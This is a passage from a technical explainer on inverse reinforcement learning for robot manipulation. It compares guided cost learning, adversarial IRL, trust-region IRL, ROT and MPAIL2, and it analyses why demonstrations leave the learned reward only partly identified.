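The method keeps the maximum-entropy formula, with exp(−c(τ)) as the weight of a trajectory τ. Its normalising sum Z is hopeless to compute for an arm with seven joints and unknown contact physics. Finn and colleagues estimate it from the attempts the robot makes anyway, using *importance sampling*:

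Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here τ₁ … τₘ are the M attempts, and q(τ) is the probability that the robot's controller would produce trajectory τ. Dividing by q gives less weight to each attempt that follows a common path, which corrects for the controller producing some trajectories more often than others.

In the mug example, the three paths have returns of 0 for straight across the laptop, 1 for past its edge and 2 for the long way round, so the true sum is e⁰ + e¹ + e² ≈ 11.1. If the current controller chooses these paths 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the formula gives 11.1 for 100 attempts in exactly those proportions. But a batch of ten attempts has about a 60% chance of never taking the long way round, and a batch with eight straight paths and two past the edge gives only 4.6. A controller that chose the paths in proportion to exp(return), or 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, would give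 11.1 from any single attempt, because the ratio in the formula would be the same for every path.

A better controller therefore gives a better estimate of Z, which gives a better cost, which in turn improves the controller. The full procedure is:

1. Fit a starting controller that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run it on the robot a few times and add these attempts to a store of all earlier ones.
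3. Update the cost, a small neural network, using the demonstrations and the stored attempts.
4. Fit a simple linear model of how the arm moved in the latest attempts, and use it to improve the controller for the new cost. Cap the change, so that the controller doesn't commit itself to a poor early cost.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 3 follows the gradient

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇c(demonstration i) − Σⱼ (wⱼ / W) ∇c(attempt j), where wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) and W = Σⱼ wⱼ

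This is the maximum-entropy gradient with weighted attempts in place of the sum over all trajectories. Moving against the gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the attempts. Attempts get the most weight when they have a low cost under the current cost function but the controller rarely produces them.

A neural network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many useless ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the cost along a trajectory. The other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits putting a plate in a rack but not stirring a pot.

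### The plate and the almonds

They tested the method on a PR2, a research robot, controlling the torque in the seven joints of one arm. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, whose position it could find only through its camera. People guided the arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, although the paper's appendix gives 20 for the plate task. The older method in the comparison, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but doesn't adapt the controller that produces them.

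| | Attempts used to learn the cost | Controller learned along with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost | Relative entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 90 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring almonds | 75 and 130, for two cup positions | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |
| Pouring almonds, simpler cost without a neural network | 120 | 0% | not tested | 0% |

The pouring figures are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. Each attempt lasted five seconds, so 90 attempts took seven and a half minutes of motion, not counting resets. Finn and colleagues also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but it produced a fast, overly aggressive movement that cracked one of the plates during learning.

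The weak result, 34%, comes from keeping the finished cost function and training a new controller on it for a new cup position. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex movements, the learned cost function tends to account for the demonstrations only near the paths the robot has tried. They recommend keeping the controller and discarding the cost function. This works, but each new cup position then needs its own 75 to 130 attempts, which defeats much of the purpose of learning a reward.

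### The trouble with a moving reward

*Adversarial IRL* takes its reward from a classifier, called a discriminator, that learns to tell demonstrations from the robot's attempts. An attempt scores well if it looks like a demonstration. The policy improves a little on this reward, the classifier trains on the new attempts, and the cycle repeats. This avoids estimating Z or solving a full RL problem.

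The drawback is that the classifier only describes how the demonstrations differ from the robot's current behaviour. Suppose the arm tips the mug at first. The classifier learns to use tilt to distinguish the robot's attempts from the demonstrations, so the reward favours an upright mug. Once the arm holds the mug upright, tilt no longer distinguishes them, and the classifier may use speed instead. The reward for keeping the mug upright then fades, and the tipping can return. RL also relies on *value estimates*, which are predictions of future reward that go out of date whenever the reward changes.

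A very accurate classifier also causes trouble. If it recognises every attempt as the robot's, all attempts score about equally badly and the policy receives no signal about which was better. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial methods typically fail when the classifier is perfect.

Their remedy, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the reward and the policy matched. Classic maximum causal entropy IRL is stable because it finds the best policy for each reward before changing the reward again. Diwan and colleagues get the same match from a small policy update, by correcting the reward afterwards:

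1. Propose a change to the reward with step size ε.
2. Improve the policy for the proposed reward, but only within a *trust region*, a limit on how far the policy may move in one round.
3. Shrink the reward's step to ε / (1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back.

If the limit had no effect, η is 0 and the full change applies. If η is 3, only a quarter of the change applies. Diwan and colleagues prove that the new policy is then the best one for the corrected reward, and that each round brings the policy closer to the expert. The guarantee holds only approximately with neural networks.

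The method's aggregate score in tests was 2.4 times that of earlier methods. Its rewards were also easier to reuse, which had been a problem for guided cost learning. When Diwan and colleagues froze a learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch, the normalised score on a simulated four-legged "ant" fell from 0.91 to 0.63. With AIRL, a widely used adversarial method, it fell from 0.59 to 0.10.

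But all these tests took place in simulation, including those on models of two commercial Unitree robots, and most of the demonstrations came from trained policies instead of people. The runs took tens to hundreds of millions of steps. At ten actions a second, a real robot would have to run nonstop for more than eleven days to complete ten million steps, and for nearly four months to complete a hundred million. The trust region makes learning steadier, but training still takes too many steps to be practical on a real robot.

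Haldar and colleagues' method, ROT, uses no discriminator. It compares each attempt with a demonstration by *optimal transport*, which pairs up the frames of the two recordings so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The reward for a frame is minus its share of the mismatch. This rule changes much less during training than a classifier does. The robot starts from a cloned policy, and an extra term keeps it close to that policy as long as the cloned actions still look better than its own.

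ROT trained a real xArm robot on 14 manipulation tasks, with one joystick demonstration and one hour of practice for each. It succeeded in 90.1% of tests on average, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy alone and 14.6% for an adversarial method that started from the same policy. The tests varied the starting position but kept the goal fixed. Because the reward measures resemblance to one recording, it would probably be a poor guide if the target moved.

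### MPAIL2

Han and colleagues, at the University of Washington, kept the adversarial reward but gave the robot a model of what its actions do. Their system, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks and learns everything from its own attempts and 10 to 15 demonstrations per task. It doesn't use the demonstrator's motor commands. It trains five networks together:

- An encoder compresses two camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the arm's joint readings, into 512 numbers that serve as the state.
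- A dynamics model predicts how those numbers will change after an action. Together with the encoder, it forms a *latent world model*, meaning that it makes predictions in this compressed form and not in pixels.
- A reward network scores each change of state. It learns to give high scores to changes in the demonstrations and low ones to changes in the robot's own attempts.
- A value network estimates the reward still to come after the end of a plan.
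- A policy network suggests plans.

About ten times a second, the planner tries out 512 plans of seven actions each in the world model. It generates new plans around the 64 best and repeats this five times before the arm moves. Seven actions cover only about 0.7 seconds, so the planner relies on the value network to estimate the reward after that.

MPAIL2 trains the reward on every attempt so far instead of only the latest ones, which should help the reward keep penalising old mistakes. The planner also uses the newest reward immediately, while the policy network needs more training to adjust to it. The encoder and dynamics model are trained only to predict, so a changing reward cannot distort them. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value networks shape the encoder as well, in a simulated version of block pushing, the encoder mapped the demonstrations to almost a single point in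 four of five runs. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

The experiments on real arms covered three tasks: pushing a 5-centimetre block past a line, picking up a small block and placing it past a line, and putting a mug on a plate when both could be anywhere in a marked area. The figures below are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. A checkpoint is a copy of the networks that the software saves every ten attempts.

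| | Push a block | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best checkpoint | 100 | 82 | 55 |
| MPAIL2, last checkpoint | 62 | 68 | 35 |
| Without the planner, best | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Without the planner, last | 34 | 16 | 2 |
| Without the planner or the world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| RL with a given reward and demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best checkpoints came after 100 to 150 attempts on average. For pick-and-place, that took less than 40 minutes, including resets and computing time.

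Without the planner, the robot learned something but often lost it again. Without both the planner and the world model, the arm spent most of its attempts reaching for the edges of its workspace. Han and colleagues tested the effect of the stored attempts only in simulation. When the reward, value and policy networks learned only from recent attempts, success at pushing a block using camera images never rose above 4%, compared with 73 to 82% for the full system.

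But the planner doesn't always help. In the same simulated task, after 200 rounds of training, MPAIL2 succeeded 70% of the time with the planner and 36% with the policy network alone. After 500 rounds, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. By then the reward had settled and the policy had caught up, while the planner had become worse at finding good plans. A system that switched to the policy at the right moment might avoid some of the decline between the best and last checkpoints.

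With practice, the real robot arm learned to recover from mistakes. When the cloned policy missed the block, it often finished the movement with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same in its first few minutes. After about ten minutes of training, it had learned to go back and try the grasp again, even though none of the demonstrations labelled a missed grasp as a failure.

### New tasks and plain video

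Han and colleagues then tested whether a trained robot learns a related task faster. They took the networks trained on block pushing and trained them further to push the block the other way. The best checkpoint reached 90% after 60 attempts, or about 20 minutes. Training from scratch took 140 attempts, or about 50 minutes, to reach 88%. In pick-and-place, the best checkpoint reached 94% with the earlier networks and 53% without them.

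At the last checkpoints, however, the robot that started with the earlier networks was at 64% on pushing, while the one trained from scratch was at 80%. On pick-and-place, they were at 47% and 43%, with large differences between runs. Starting with the earlier networks saves time, but these runs don't show that it leads to a better robot if training continues.

Transferring only the encoder and the dynamics model worked about as well as transferring all the networks, so the benefit came mainly from what the robot had already learned about how blocks and grippers move. As with the almonds, the learned reward was not worth keeping. It added little here, which makes sense because it favoured the wrong direction.

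In the last experiment, the robot had only video from a camera fixed to the table. Most of the earlier demonstrations had included joint positions and speeds, from which software can largely reconstruct the missing motor commands, as Han and colleagues did in one comparison. With video alone, the robot learned to push the block with 63% success at the best checkpoint and 59% at the last. Behaviour cloning reached 26%, even though it was given the motor commands. The videos showed the robot itself under remote control, so the result doesn't yet extend to videos of people.

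### How far the numbers go

Han and colleagues tested the saved checkpoints and reported the best one's results as their headline figures. A user at home could not choose a checkpoint this way without running dozens of trials. Picking the best also inflates the score. If five checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70% and each were tested 17 times, the best score would average about 82%, purely by luck. The effect here may be smaller or larger, but the last checkpoint's score is a safer guide to what a user would get.

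By that measure, MPAIL2 clearly beat behaviour cloning on one of the three original tasks. It scored 68% to cloning's 12% on pick-and-place, about the same on the mug (35% to 34%), and worse on pushing (62% to 94%). The cloning results are also erratic. When the block had to go the other way, cloning succeeded in only 26% of tests, even with demonstrations of that direction. Han and colleagues think cloning does well when the objects start within the range the demonstrations cover and often fails outside it, so a few better-placed demonstrations might have changed the comparison.

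Simulation would have predicted the wrong winner for pushing. In simulation, cloning from images reached only 32%, far behind MPAIL2. Han and colleagues suggest that the real block was easier to control because friction was higher and the motors were slower.

RL's zeros need even more careful interpretation. The baseline is RLPD, an established method for RL with demonstrations, and it received motor commands and a reward, which MPAIL2 did without. It never succeeded in the real trials, and doubling its practice on the pushing task to 300 attempts made no visible difference. A method that never touches the block is a poor basis for comparison. RLPD reached 60% in a simulated version where it received exact positions instead of images, so the software seems sound. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, almost all earlier real-robot results with RLPD used vision networks trained beforehand, which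 were not allowed in this comparison. Real-robot RL can work well with such networks and a person who steps in to correct mistakes. The zeros support a claim about learning from scratch with very few attempts, but they don't show that IRL is generally better than RL.

It is also uncertain how well the learned reward represents the task. In real block pushing, the reward was higher in attempts where the block ended closer to the goal. But Han and colleagues found correlations of similar strength with untrained reward networks. Almost any number computed from a picture of the table depends on where the block is. The direction of the correlation was random without training and reliably correct with it, which is a useful but modest achievement.

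All the tasks involved one arm at a table, within a small box-shaped workspace that kept it from doing harm. The system has not been tested on longer tasks or higher-resolution images, and all the real-robot results come from the group that built it.

### What is new since 2016

Han and colleagues call MPAIL2 the first IRL method to learn visual manipulation in the real world from scratch, a claim that depends on its qualifiers. Ten years earlier, guided cost learning trained a real robot to pour almonds using a camera, but it started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations and used visual features trained on 3,000 images of them. By Han and colleagues' account, *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das and colleagues, 2020) also relied on prior modelling and pre-trained visual features. They credit *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning With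 Self-Attention Dynamics Model* (Sun and colleagues, 2021) with learning to reach for a target from images on a real robot, and they based their version of MPAIL2 without the planner on that method. ROT had higher success rates on more tasks, but it started from a cloned policy and so needed the demonstrator's motor commands. Han and colleagues didn't compare MPAIL2 with ROT.

| | Guided cost learning (2016) | ROT (2022) | MPAIL2 (2026) |
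|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per task | 20 to 30, guiding the arm by hand | 1, by joystick | 10 to 15, by remote control |
| Starting point | Controller fitted to the demonstrations | Cloned policy | Untrained networks |
| Practice on the robot | 75 to 130 attempts | 1 hour, about 6,000 steps | 100 to 150 attempts to the best checkpoint |
| Input | Joint and gripper readings, plus visual features for pouring | Camera images | Camera images and joint readings |

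The number of attempts has barely changed in ten years, but the preparation has shrunk. MPAIL2 needs fewer demonstrations than guided cost learning, and no starting controller or pre-trained visual features. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), which takes its reward from first-person videos of people, the robot also made 100 practice attempts at tasks such as opening a microwave and folding a cloth, starting from a policy trained on ten remote-controlled demonstrations.

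In the MPAIL2 trials, an operator put the objects back by hand after every attempt, so 40 minutes of robot practice also took about 40 minutes of a person's time. A hundred attempts would take little of anyone's time if the robot could practise alone overnight. In those 40 minutes, at 20 seconds each, the operator could have recorded about 120 more demonstrations for behaviour cloning, which had only ten to learn pick-and-place from. Han and colleagues gave both methods the same number of demonstrations but didn't compare them at equal human effort, the comparison that would matter most to somebody deciding how to train a robot.

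## Why do demonstrations leave the reward undecided?

Even if a robot had unlimited practice time and a perfect record of how a person behaves in every situation, IRL would not identify a single reward, because many different rewards predict exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call such a reward *partially identifiable*. The rewards that fit may lead to the same behaviour while nothing changes, but to very different behaviour once a gripper wears out or the robot moves to another room. A learned reward is therefore risky to reuse, even without the problem guided cost learning had when the cup moved.

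### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The simplest example is a constant reward. If the arm earns five points a second whatever it does, and the task always takes the same time, then every behaviour earns the same total and whatever the person did was optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, writes out the condition that a reward has to meet. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy, and let P_a hold the same probabilities when the person always takes action a. The policy is optimal if, for every action a,

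(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≤ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the return the person can expect from each state. The full condition requires that departing from the policy never leads to better states on average. Setting R to zero satisfies this condition for any policy.

Ng and Russell chose, from the remaining rewards, one under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also capped the size of the reward and added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. These rules select a reward, but they come from the algorithm's designer, not from the demonstrations.

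Under the Boltzmann model, a person with a constant reward would choose at random. Someone who takes the long way round the laptop nine times in ten is clearly not choosing at random, so the model rules out a constant reward. A less obvious family of rewards still fits the demonstrations under this model.

### Potential shaping

Engineers often speed up RL by adding hints to the reward, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal. This can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but didn't punish it for heading away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on every lap.

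Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that never does this. Give every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and add

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it enters a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves, so riding in circles no longer earns anything extra.

The proof takes only a few lines. Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms come to

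[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

Along a trajectory, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. The last one vanishes if the potential is zero where the task ends, or if the task goes on forever and discounting shrinks it to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every trajectory from that state gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

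Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment.

Potential shaping is useful to an engineer who already has a reward, but it keeps IRL from identifying the reward behind a demonstration. A person would behave identically under the original reward and a shaped version. The Boltzmann model also gives every option the same probability under both, because the extra −φ(s₀) multiplies every option's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the formula divides by the sum.

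### A slipping gripper

In a simple example, a robot arm can move a mug left to spot A or right to spot B. Moving left keeps the mug clear of the laptop and earns a reward of 1, while moving right carries it over the keyboard and earns 0. The next step ends the task from either spot and gives no further reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the shaping function φ is 10 at B and 0 everywhere else.

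| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move left, to A | 1 | 1 |
| End the task from A | 0 | 0 |
| Move right, to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| End the task from B | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Return for going left | 1 | 1 |
| Return for going right | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

The returns match, so no demonstration with this gripper can rule out the shaped reward. Suppose the gripper then wears, and a mug carried to the right slips and ends up at A. The robot has stored its reward as a score for each action in each state, so it still gives moving right a score of 9. But it no longer passes through B, so it never loses the 10. Moving right therefore appears to be worth 9 and moving left 1, so the robot carries the mug over the keyboard.

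The gripper does not have to fail every time. If it slips with probability p, the shaped return for going right is 9 − 9(1 − p) = 9p, which exceeds 1 once p is above about 11%. With φ(B) = 1,000, which fits the original demonstrations equally well, one slip in every 900 attempts would be enough. For any such change in the hardware, however small, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly will fail.

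Changing how much the robot values later steps has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.9, going right appears to be worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, which again beats going left.

Letting the reward depend on where the mug ends up as well as on the action doesn't fix the problem. The correct shaped reward for "move right, end at A" would then be 0, but the demonstrations contain no such event, so they don't determine its score. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any expected value.

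Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the possible error as a distance between two rewards, where 1 is the maximum. The distance can reach 1 even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state, or with almost any change in the discount factor.

These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, and a learning algorithm may settle on a better one. For example, a network that favours smooth rewards is unlikely to assign +9 and −10 to neighbouring steps. But the theorems rule out any guarantee of a better reward, and the differences in dynamics that can cause trouble are always present on hardware. Joints wear, simulators get friction wrong, and a person guiding an arm by hand isn't subject to the delays of its motors.

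### What unlimited data would settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when the person follows a maximum causal entropy policy, meaning one that trades reward against keeping its choices random. Take the observed policy π and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

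is a reward under which π is exactly the best policy. Here λ is the weight on randomness and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The last two terms are potential shaping, with φ = −v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 unknown rewards. The policy has only 9 independent probabilities per state, because the ten must sum to 1, so it provides 9,000 constraints. That leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom in the reward, which more demonstrations cannot remove.

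Skalse and colleagues did this for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each and a single fixed environment. Their rewards can also depend on the next state.

| Data | What stays undecided |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the person visits |
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping, how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes, and anything about states nobody can reach |
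| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of any pieces of trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Only steps that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of any pieces, with no errors | The scale of the reward at least, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of single-step rewards |

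A person who never errs reveals only which of two pieces is better. If they sometimes pick the worse one, how often they do so shows how close the two are in reward. This requires the errors to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and each comparison to be repeated many times.

Comparing pieces would also fix the gripper example if the reward depends only on the state and the action. A person who compared only the two movements would rate moving left above moving right, which would rule out the 9. But they would have to judge each movement without thinking about where it leads, which is an odd thing to ask of someone.

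### Watching in more than one environment

Demonstrations made under different conditions can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but more of the same demonstrations cannot. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from two demonstrators with the same reward usually determine that reward, up to an added constant, if the two act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently. The 1,000-state example then has 10,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values of v, 1,000 for each demonstrator.

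In the gripper example, a person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time under either reward. If the same person works with the slipping gripper and knows that it slips, they still go left 73% of the time under the true reward, but only 0.03% of the time under the shaped reward. A single move to the left would therefore be strong evidence against the shaped reward.

Deadlines can also help identify the reward. Near the end of a task, people have little future to plan for, so their choices reveal immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time, the value of each final state is known, and the possible actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

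Researchers may not need many environments if they can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for the case where a learner can observe a person in any chosen environment. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds only a fixed number of environments. For a robot, a new environment might have a heavier mug, a different gripper or a slower arm.

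If the environments used in this approach are too similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in estimating the person's behaviour become large errors in the reward. The approach also requires knowing how the environments differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied a small artificial task with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

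### Ten demonstrations of the same desk

Real datasets are small, which adds a more ordinary ambiguity. Suppose a lamp stands beside the laptop in every demonstration, so that the three earlier paths (straight across, past the edge and the long way round) have clearances of 0, 1 and 2 from both objects. The earlier maximum-entropy fit gave clearance a weight of 1.24, but with two features the data fix only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.24 for the laptop and 0 for the lamp, 0 and 1.24, and −1.76 and 3 all fit equally well. With the last pair, the robot would carry the mug towards the laptop if somebody moved the lamp.

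A small penalty on large weights would split the total about evenly, at 0.62 each. If somebody takes the lamp away, only half the weight remains, so the predicted chance of going straight across the laptop rises from 6% to 16%.

Features missing from the list cause a different error. Suppose the person avoids the laptop only when it is open, and the software records distance but not whether the laptop is open. The person goes straight across in the half of the demonstrations where the laptop is closed and takes the long way in the half where it is open. The average clearance is 1, the same as random choice would give, so the fitted weight is 0. This weight wrongly implies that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

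Learning features from camera images makes it less likely that an important feature is missing. But it also adds thousands of others, such as the colour of the desk or the time of day, that may happen to coincide with what the person cares about.

One demonstration with the lamp on the other side of the room would distinguish the lamp from the laptop, and so would a few words from the person. An *active* method is designed to select the demonstration that would help most. Bajgar and colleagues use the distribution over rewards from Bayesian IRL to choose the next demonstration's starting state, aiming either to reduce uncertainty as much as possible or to improve the resulting policy. They tested this in grid worlds, driving and landing simulators, and video games, but not on a robot. New starting states don't change the dynamics, so they help with the lamp ambiguity but not the gripper one.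 Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a dataset of a given size can reveal.

### Could not, or did not want to

A person with a short reach puts every mug on the lower shelf. A robot that takes this for a preference will leave the upper shelf empty, even though its own arm reaches it easily. As with the chair that blocked the straight path, the software has the wrong list of the options open to the person. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found cases where a wrong list has catastrophic results.

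*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* takes the opposite starting point. It usually assumes that the reward is already known, and infers which actions or states were off limits. With C as the set of limits, the maximum-entropy formula becomes

P(ζ | C) = exp(r(ζ)) / Z_C if ζ respects C, and 0 otherwise

where Z_C sums only over trajectories that respect the limits. The method looks for limits that make the demonstrations much more probable, starting with tempting paths that the person never took.

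Suppose the person is known to want the shortest route, with returns of 2 for going straight across, 1 for going past the edge and 0 for going the long way. In ten trips, they go past the edge seven times and take the long way three times. If all three paths are allowed, the chance that all ten trips avoid the straight path is about 1 in 56,000. If the straight path is off limits, the model predicts the edge for 73% of trips and the long way for 27%, close to the observed 70% and 30%.

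Ordinary IRL with clearance as its only feature does much worse on the same trips. It fits a weight of about 0.47 and predicts the straight path for 19% of trips, the edge for 31% and the long way for half.

If the bonus for speed is large enough, a robot will accept a penalty for crossing over the laptop, but it won't cross a hard limit. The method can't identify the reason for a limit, though. A chair in the way, a short arm and a rule against carrying coffee over keyboards would all produce the same ten trips, and once the chair is gone, the robot should obey only the rule. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to record what the demonstrator was able to do, or ask the demonstrator. The method may also treat a path as forbidden because nobody tried it, especially when the dataset is small.

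### Preferences and mistakes

So far the software has known how the person turns wants into actions. If it has to learn that as well, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Suppose somebody who usually takes the long way cuts across the desk once and spills coffee on the laptop. Here are four explanations:

- They wanted to keep the laptop dry and made a mistake.
- They wanted every movement exactly as it happened, including the spill, and made no mistakes.
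- They wanted nothing, and habit produced all the movements.
- They wanted to spill coffee and are very bad at getting what they want.

The last explanation is the first with the signs of both β and r reversed. In the Boltzmann formula, exp((−β) × (−r)) equals exp(β × r), so a person who tends to choose the worst option under the opposite reward behaves exactly like a person who tends to choose the best option under the original reward. More observations of the same kind don't help to decide between the explanations, because each one can account for everything the person does.

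In a 2018 no-free-lunch argument, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, absurd solutions remain even if the learner favours the simplest combination of a reward and a model of behaviour. For example, reversing the sign of the reward and assuming that the person minimises it rather than maximises it predicts the same behaviour, and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. The explanation that people wanted exactly what they did needs only a description of their behaviour, while an accurate account of their wants and errors may be considerably longer.

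IRL is still possible if we add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann model with a positive β already contains one, since it assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Another would be that somebody who swears after a spill didn't want the spill to happen. Swearing is behaviour too, so the software can only use it if somebody has specified what it means. IRL therefore depends on an account of human error that comes from outside the data.

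Shah and colleagues (2019) learned both the model of behaviour and the reward, in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Any model of how demonstrators' behavior depends on their reward will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors do harm. Skalse and Abate answered this exactly for three standard models, assuming unlimited data and a correct description of the environment. They asked whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The second test is stricter and arguably more relevant to a robot, because RL on hardware seldom finds the best policy and so needs a reward that also ranks mediocre policies correctly.

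| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the right best policy | Errors that still leave the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, applied to each action | Any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action is the most frequent one in every state | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness, and nothing else |
| Perfect optimality | None | The ranking stays undecided even if the model is right, except in a trivial case |

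A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the learned reward. (With few demonstrations it also makes the software too confident or too cautious, as with the single detour round the laptop.)

Even a person who follows another standard model can break the condition in the first row. Suppose going left leads to one route with a return of 1, and going right leads to three routes with a return of 0.5 each. Under the maximum-entropy model, left has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and right has a weight of 3 × e⁰·⁵ ≈ 4.9, so the person goes right about 65% of the time. Software that applies the Boltzmann model to each action, with β = 1, will conclude that right is better by 0.6, although the best route is on the left.

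None of the three models guarantees even a correct optimal policy if the software is wrong about how actions change the environment or how strongly the person discounts the future. Software for an arm that handles real objects is almost certain to be slightly wrong about how actions change the environment.

As with the gripper, these results are about what can be guaranteed, and a small error in the model may do little damage in a particular case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even if it never becomes exact.

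### Does the robot need the true reward?

For some purposes, this ambiguity doesn't matter. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only performance, not the accuracy of the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most kinds of data, any reward that fits the data is good enough if the robot will use it to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. The main exception is comparisons without errors, because they don't show whether a faster trip is worth a small chance of a spill.

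This is a good answer for a machine that does one job in one place. But a reward that works only in the conditions where people gave the demonstrations has lost its main advantage over behaviour cloning, which may take less effort.

Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a compromise called repeated IRL. The agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and whenever it does noticeably worse than the person would, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of these mistakes small over the series. The agent doesn't have to settle every ambiguity in advance, because a new task exposes the ones that affect it. On a physical robot, though, the person may discover that the reward is wrong only after the robot has carried the mug over the keyboard.

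## What changes when the signals come from real people?

Many IRL experiments use a program to simulate the person. The program has a reward, computes the return of every option, and chooses among the options with exactly the probabilities given by the Boltzmann model. The learner then tries to recover the reward using the same formula, features and often the same β.

Testing with simulated people lets the experimenter check the software against a known right answer, but it overstates how well the method works with real people. A simulated person's mistakes are random, so they average out as the data grow. A real person who tips the mug slightly whenever they push the robot's arm makes the same mistake every time, so more pushes only strengthen the software's wrong inference that they want the mug tipped.

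### The detour with a less careful person

In the earlier example with β = 1, one trip the long way round raised the probability of "avoid the laptop" from 50% to about 88%. With β = 0.5, which describes a less careful person, the Boltzmann model predicts the following:

| Path | If the person wants the shortest path | If the person wants to avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.51 | 0.19 |
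| Past the edge | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Long way round | 0.19 | 0.51 |

P(avoid the laptop | long way round) = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.19) ≈ 0.73

The evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Suppose the software assumes β = 1 while people behave as if β were 0.5, and the two rewards are equally common. After such a trip, the software reports 88% confidence but is right only 73% of the time, so it errs about once in four trips instead of once in eight. A robot that asks for help only when it is less than 80% sure would not ask when it should. Tests with a simulated person whose β is 1 would never reveal the problem, however many were run, because the 88% would be correct for that person.

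### Pushing the arm

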